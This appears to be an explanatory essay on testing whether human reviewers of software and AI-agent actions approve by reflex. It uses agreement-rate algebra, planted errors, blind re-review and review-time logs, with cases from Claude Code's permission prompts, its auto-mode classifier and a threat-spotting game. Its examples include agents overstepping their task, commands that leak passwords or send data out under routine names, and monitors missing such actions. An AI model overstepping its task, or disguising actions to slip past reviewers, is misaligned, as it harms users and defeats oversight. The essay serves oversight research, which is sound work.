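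## What agreement rates show, and tests for default approval

Polish job-centre clerks changed only 0.58% of the software's results. Whether this means they approved nearly everything without looking depends on how often the software was wrong.

### Why the same rate fits very different reviewers

Let p be the error rate, H the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate. The wrong items that a reviewer catches make up pH of all items, and the sound items that the reviewer rejects by mistake make up (1 − p)F. The reviewer approves everything else, so

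agreement rate = 1 − [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose three reviewers each receive 10,000 items, of which 300 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Agreement rate | Wrong items approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0 |
| Good but fallible | 60% | 1.2% | 97% | 120 |
| Rejects 3% at random | 3% | 3% | 97% | 291 |

The agreement rate is the same for a perfect reviewer and for one who never looks at the items. It also changes with the software's error rate, even if the reviewer works the same way. The fallible reviewer in the table would agree 87% of the time if a fifth of the items were wrong, and almost 99% of the time if one in a thousand were.

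A reviewer who approves everything may still be acting sensibly, because approving nearly everything is the best policy when errors are rare and the evidence is weak.

### What a low rejection rate can prove

An agreement rate says more when someone has an independent estimate of the error rate. Let R be the share of items that the reviewer rejects, so that R = pH + (1 − p)F. The second term cannot be negative, so pH cannot exceed R, and therefore

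H ≤ R / p

If 10% of items are wrong and a reviewer rejects 3% of items, the reviewer catches at most 30% of the errors, and catches that many only if every rejection is correct. This limit holds however long the reviewer spends on each item.

If the review adds information, H also has a lower limit. R is a weighted average of H and F, so when H is above F, H must also be above R. With these figures, an informative reviewer catches between 3% and 30% of the errors.

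If the Polish software was wrong in 5% of cases, the clerks corrected at most 12% of its mistakes. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. By the same formula, if more than 5% of the recommendations were wrong, the officers must have missed some errors; otherwise they could have caught them all.

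### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a manual mode in which it asks for permission before running most commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. The company acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe, but takes the high rate as a sign that many people are clicking by reflex.

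The rate by itself does not support that conclusion. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous. A user who rejected every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9% of prompts. Actual users reject about 30 times as many commands. Some of those extra rejections may be reasonable, such as when a harmless command is part of an approach the user dislikes.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, so they are willing to say no, at least to plans. But a plan is easier to find fault with than a routine command, and rejecting one may be a way to ask for changes. The gap between 39% and 3% could arise because users review plans more closely, because plans are more often unsatisfactory, or both.

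Users' settings are better evidence of default approval. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had created a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Nobody reviews the commands these settings let through, and the 97% covers only commands that still produce prompts.

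For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about such decisions. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired of the prompts. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

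### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic also measured a catch rate directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

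Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The margin of error is about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Turan had assumed a similar decline in the simulation of tiring reviewers.

The decline could have more than one cause. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the test compared different people at different points. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Testers may also have become less willing to reject anything, without getting worse at recognising danger.

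Distinguishing these explanations requires a false-alarm rate, and Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands. If the 3% rejection rate among real users stands in for it, the result is

d′ = z(13.6%) − z(3%) = −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78

and the criterion c is about 1.5. On these figures the testers could recognise danger to some extent but demanded a lot of evidence before refusing.

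The calculation is only illustrative because it combines two populations. Real users know their own code and can lose it, while the testers had little at stake. Some of the real users' rejections are also correct. The testers' d′ was 1.2 if they refused 1% of safe commands, but only 0.2 if they refused 10%.

Anthropic gave the same 1,053 commands to auto mode, a feature in which an AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, a catch rate of 5%, compared with 15% for those it blocked. A human check after auto mode would therefore have added less than the overall catch rate of 13.6% suggests.

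The company had a commercial interest in this result, because it published the study to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The planted commands were also unusually clear cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the pipeline behind auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. It also gives users' approval rate as 93% and says that auto mode might be a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

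Anthropic's analysis of real sessions agrees with the tester study. Among sessions that its safety software flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The analysis is less well controlled than the tester study because users chose their own mode, so the people and tasks may have differed between the two groups.

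### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

People did much better in a browser game where they approved or denied an AI agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught roughly two-thirds of them.

A perfect player would have approved only 66% of the commands. A player who approved 97% could have caught at most 3/34, or 9%, of the threats. That approval rate would therefore be clear evidence of poor reviewing in this game, although we can learn little from the same rate among Claude Code's users. About 7% of players approved everything.

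The difference between catching two-thirds of threats and catching 13.6% fits the low-prevalence effect, but the two groups differed in other ways. The players volunteered for a game about spotting threats, while the testers did not know what the study was measuring. The game also rewarded suspicion. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked a harmless command that deletes old build files 45% of the time.

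Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, but 35% of commands that read passwords or other files outside the task. They approved a command called "npm run analyze" 65% of the time, although the history above the prompt showed that it would send data to an outside server. The command looks routine, so players had to read that history to notice the threat.

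### Planting errors in everyday work

Threat image projection is a permanent version of Anthropic's experiment that airports run. The software adds a realistic image of a weapon or other threat to the X-ray of a passenger's bag at an unpredictable moment. The screener searches the bag as usual and decides whether to raise the alarm. The software then shows the screener that the threat was artificial and whether they found it, and records the result. The EDPS recommends adapting the method for people who oversee automated decisions.

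An office could plant errors in loan files or AI-written summaries in the same way. It would take real items that someone had already checked carefully, add one error to each, and mix them into the reviewers' normal work. The system would have to withdraw every planted item before it took effect, whatever the reviewer decided.

Suppose a reviewer catches none of n planted errors. If the true catch rate is H and the errors are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − H)ⁿ. The highest catch rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance equals 5%:

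H = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Planted errors, none caught | Highest plausible catch rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

Each tester in Anthropic's study saw one planted command, so the results give a good estimate for the group but almost no information about any individual. A tester who approved the command might still catch most others like it.

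Default approval means approving wrong and sound items equally often, so testing for it requires comparing the rejection rate for planted errors with the rate for ordinary work. A very low catch rate alone does not quite prove it. A reviewer who rejects 3% of items at random has a 40% chance of catching none of 30 planted errors and only about a 1% chance of catching four or more. Catching four of the 30 would be a poor result, but fairly strong evidence that the reviewer is looking.

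Collecting 30 results per person can be slow. If one item in 200 contains a planted error, a reviewer must process 6,000 items, which takes 12 working days at 500 a day but 300 working days at 20 a day. Pooling results across a team is faster, but a good team average can hide one reviewer who never checks the items.

### Reviewing the same items blind

Planted errors measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error someone thought to plant. To measure how well they catch real errors, an organisation can have a second reviewer check a sample of completed cases, with plenty of time and without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The sample has to include approved cases, because those contain all the errors the first reviewer missed.

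Suppose a team reviewed 10,000 items and rejected 300. A second reviewer examines all 300, mixed with 500 items chosen at random from the 9,700 that the team approved. The second reviewer finds that 200 of the rejected items were wrong, and so were 41 of the 500 approved ones, which suggests about 795 wrong items among all 9,700 approved. The team therefore caught about 200 of 995 wrong items, a catch rate of 20%, and rejected about 100 of 9,005 correct items, a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. Given the sampling error, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 25%.

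This method needs enough real errors to count. If only one approved item in a thousand were wrong, a sample of 500 would probably contain none, and planted errors would be more practical. Any error that the second reviewer also misses counts as a correct approval, which makes the first reviewer look better than they are.

A related test has reviewers decide some cases before they see any recommendation. If they differ from the software in 20% of those cases but reject only 3% of the recommendations they are shown, the recommendations are changing many decisions. That may be an improvement if the software is better than its reviewers, so the test shows influence but not whether it is harmful. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) suggests regularly giving reviewers decisions to make without the algorithm. It also suggests adding randomly chosen people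 to the cases an algorithm has selected for investigation, so that reviewers cannot assume every case is suspect.

### Warning signs in review times

Review times are easier to collect than second opinions, since most software can already record them. One simple test compares review time with document length. At 238 words a minute, an average reader should need about four more minutes for every additional 1,000 words. A reviewer who spends 12 seconds on both a 50-word notice and a 2,000-word file is not reading all of the file.

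A similar test uses item difficulty. An organisation can ask colleagues to rate a set of items as easy or hard, or measure how long people take to judge each one without a recommendation. Reviewers who weigh the evidence should usually take longer on the harder items. Reviewers who spend the same few seconds on every item may be deciding before they can notice the difficulty.

| Pattern in the log | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
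|---|---|---|
| Too little time to read the text | The reviewer approved without reading it all | One figure settled the case, or the reviewer already knew it |
| The same time for short and long files | The reviewer approves after a fixed interval | Only one page of each file matters |
| A burst of approvals after a long pause | The reviewer approves in batches | The reviewer studied several items first and recorded the decisions together |
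| Times that fall during a shift | Attention is fading | The reviewer has learned the task, or easier cases come later |
| No extra time on planted errors that the reviewer approved | The errors went unnoticed | The reviewer saw them and thought them unimportant |

Averages can hide these patterns, as the fast-guess model showed, so the whole distribution of times matters.

The most informative use of a log is to calculate accuracy separately for fast and slow reviews. Suppose an office plants 150 errors and finds the following.

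| Review time | Planted errors caught | Ordinary items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 seconds | 2 of 50 (4%) | 4% |
| 3 to 10 seconds | 15 of 50 (30%) | 4% |
| Over 10 seconds | 30 of 50 (60%) | 4% |

Reviews under three seconds show no sign of adding information, because the reviewers rejected planted errors and ordinary items at the same rate. With only 50 planted errors in that group, the catch rate could still be slightly above 10%. The slow reviewers may be more skilled or may have had different items, so the table does not prove that an extra ten seconds would help the fast ones.

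Exam boards use the same idea to detect rapid guessing, in which someone answers a question before they could have read it. Blind guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question are right about 25% of the time, so examiners can look for the response time below which accuracy falls to that level. Some use a fixed threshold such as three seconds. Wise and Ma proposed 10% of the average time for the question, up to ten seconds, so a question that takes a minute on average gets a threshold of six seconds.

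This percentage rule works only if most people are making an effort. At Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim, it would flag only reviews shorter than 0.12 seconds. If everyone in an office rushes, the threshold has to come from another source, such as a trial in which reviewers work without time pressure.

For online surveys, Zhang and Conrad counted an answer as too fast if it took less than 300 milliseconds per word of the question, or 12 seconds for a 40-word question. But an average reader finishes 40 words in 10 seconds, so someone who read the whole question and answered at once would be counted as too fast. The threshold may be useful for finding people whose answers deserve a closer look, but falling below it doesn't prove that someone failed to read the question.

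Long reviews and visible effort don't prove much either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes subtly defective. The researchers recorded their actions and eye movements. Participants often missed the subtle defects but felt highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread what they saw.

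Faster reviews can be just as accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change. They also became more confident, so asking them how sure they were would have been a misleading way to judge their accuracy.

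### Objections to planted errors and timers

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, especially if the same few are reused, and may warn one another about them. An organisation can reduce this by basing new plants on errors that real reviews have missed and by varying when they appear. It can then compare the share of planted errors that reviewers catch with the share of real errors they catch, using a blind second review to estimate the latter. If reviewers catch 80% of the plants and 20% of the real errors, the plants are probably too obvious or too easy to recognise as plants.

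Planting errors also makes errors more common. If one item in 1,000 is wrong and an office adds a planted error to one in 100, reviewers encounter about 11 times as many errors. This may make them more alert, in which case the test would overstate how well they did before it began. The problem matters less if the office never stops planting errors, because reviewers then always work under the conditions of the test. The extra alertness may also be worth having, as the search experiments with added targets suggest.

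A harder problem is that testers can plant only the errors they have thought of. As the browser game showed, a reviewer who catches an obviously destructive command may still miss a routine one that leaks passwords. Results should therefore be reported separately for each type of error. Failure is easier to interpret than success. A reviewer who repeatedly approves obvious errors is unlikely to be catching subtle ones of the same kind, but catching the obvious ones does not show that a reviewer also catches the subtle ones.

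Timers can be counterproductive if they become a target. If the approve button is disabled for 30 seconds, a reviewer can spend the time on email. Recorded review times will then rise without any improvement in catches, which is one reason to collect both. A target for rejections has the same weakness, because a reviewer can meet a 3% quota by rejecting 3% of items at random. Review times and rejection rates are more useful for deciding where to investigate than for judging individuals.

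Monitoring can also discourage the behaviour it is meant to protect. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that reviewers who feel watched may become less willing to question an algorithm openly. It cites the Polish job centres, where a handbook told clerks that the system recorded every correction. Explaining the purpose of the tests in advance and reporting most results for teams rather than named people may both help.

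### What regulators ask organisations to measure

European data protection law restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. An organisation cannot avoid these rules by adding a person who approves by default, because the person's involvement must be meaningful. It therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers do, and regulators have begun to describe what this evidence should look like.

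The Dutch authority calls the rejection rate a simple measure and a starting point for further investigation. It also recommends "mystery shopping", in which an organisation plants misleading data or outputs and checks whether reviewers detect them. It advises organisations to track complaints and objections from the people affected, and to ask how much time reviewers usually have and how many cases they handle a day. The authority says the ideal amount of time depends on the decision. This advice comes from a consultation document, and the authority had developed guidelines by July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

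In its audit guidance *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and to log every time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. The ICO also suggests considering mystery shopping, which is important because a log of overrides alone would not show the errors that reviewers approved.

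The EDPS recommends regular external audits of how far reviewers rely on a system uncritically and whether they have enough time and information to intervene. It also describes having two people judge the same case without knowing each other's decision. This is meant to improve the decision itself, but auditors could also use the disagreements to choose which cases to examine.

Evidence of default approval could change how an organisation has to classify its system. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft and not a regulator's rule, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose levels of autonomy for AI agents in banking. At one level, a person approves every important action. If the logs show that approvals are consistently reflexive, the system counts as the next level up, where the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when uncertain or when it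 meets a defined hazard. Hsu and colleagues suggest checking the distribution of approval times, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and how many deliberately inserted mistakes they catch.

An organisation that does well on these tests still has to review every decision, not just a sample. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (draft guidance, updated March 2026) says that meaningful human involvement is required in every decision about a person. Occasional spot-checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions remain fully automated. An organisation can use samples to test whether its reviewers catch errors, but it must give them enough time for every case.
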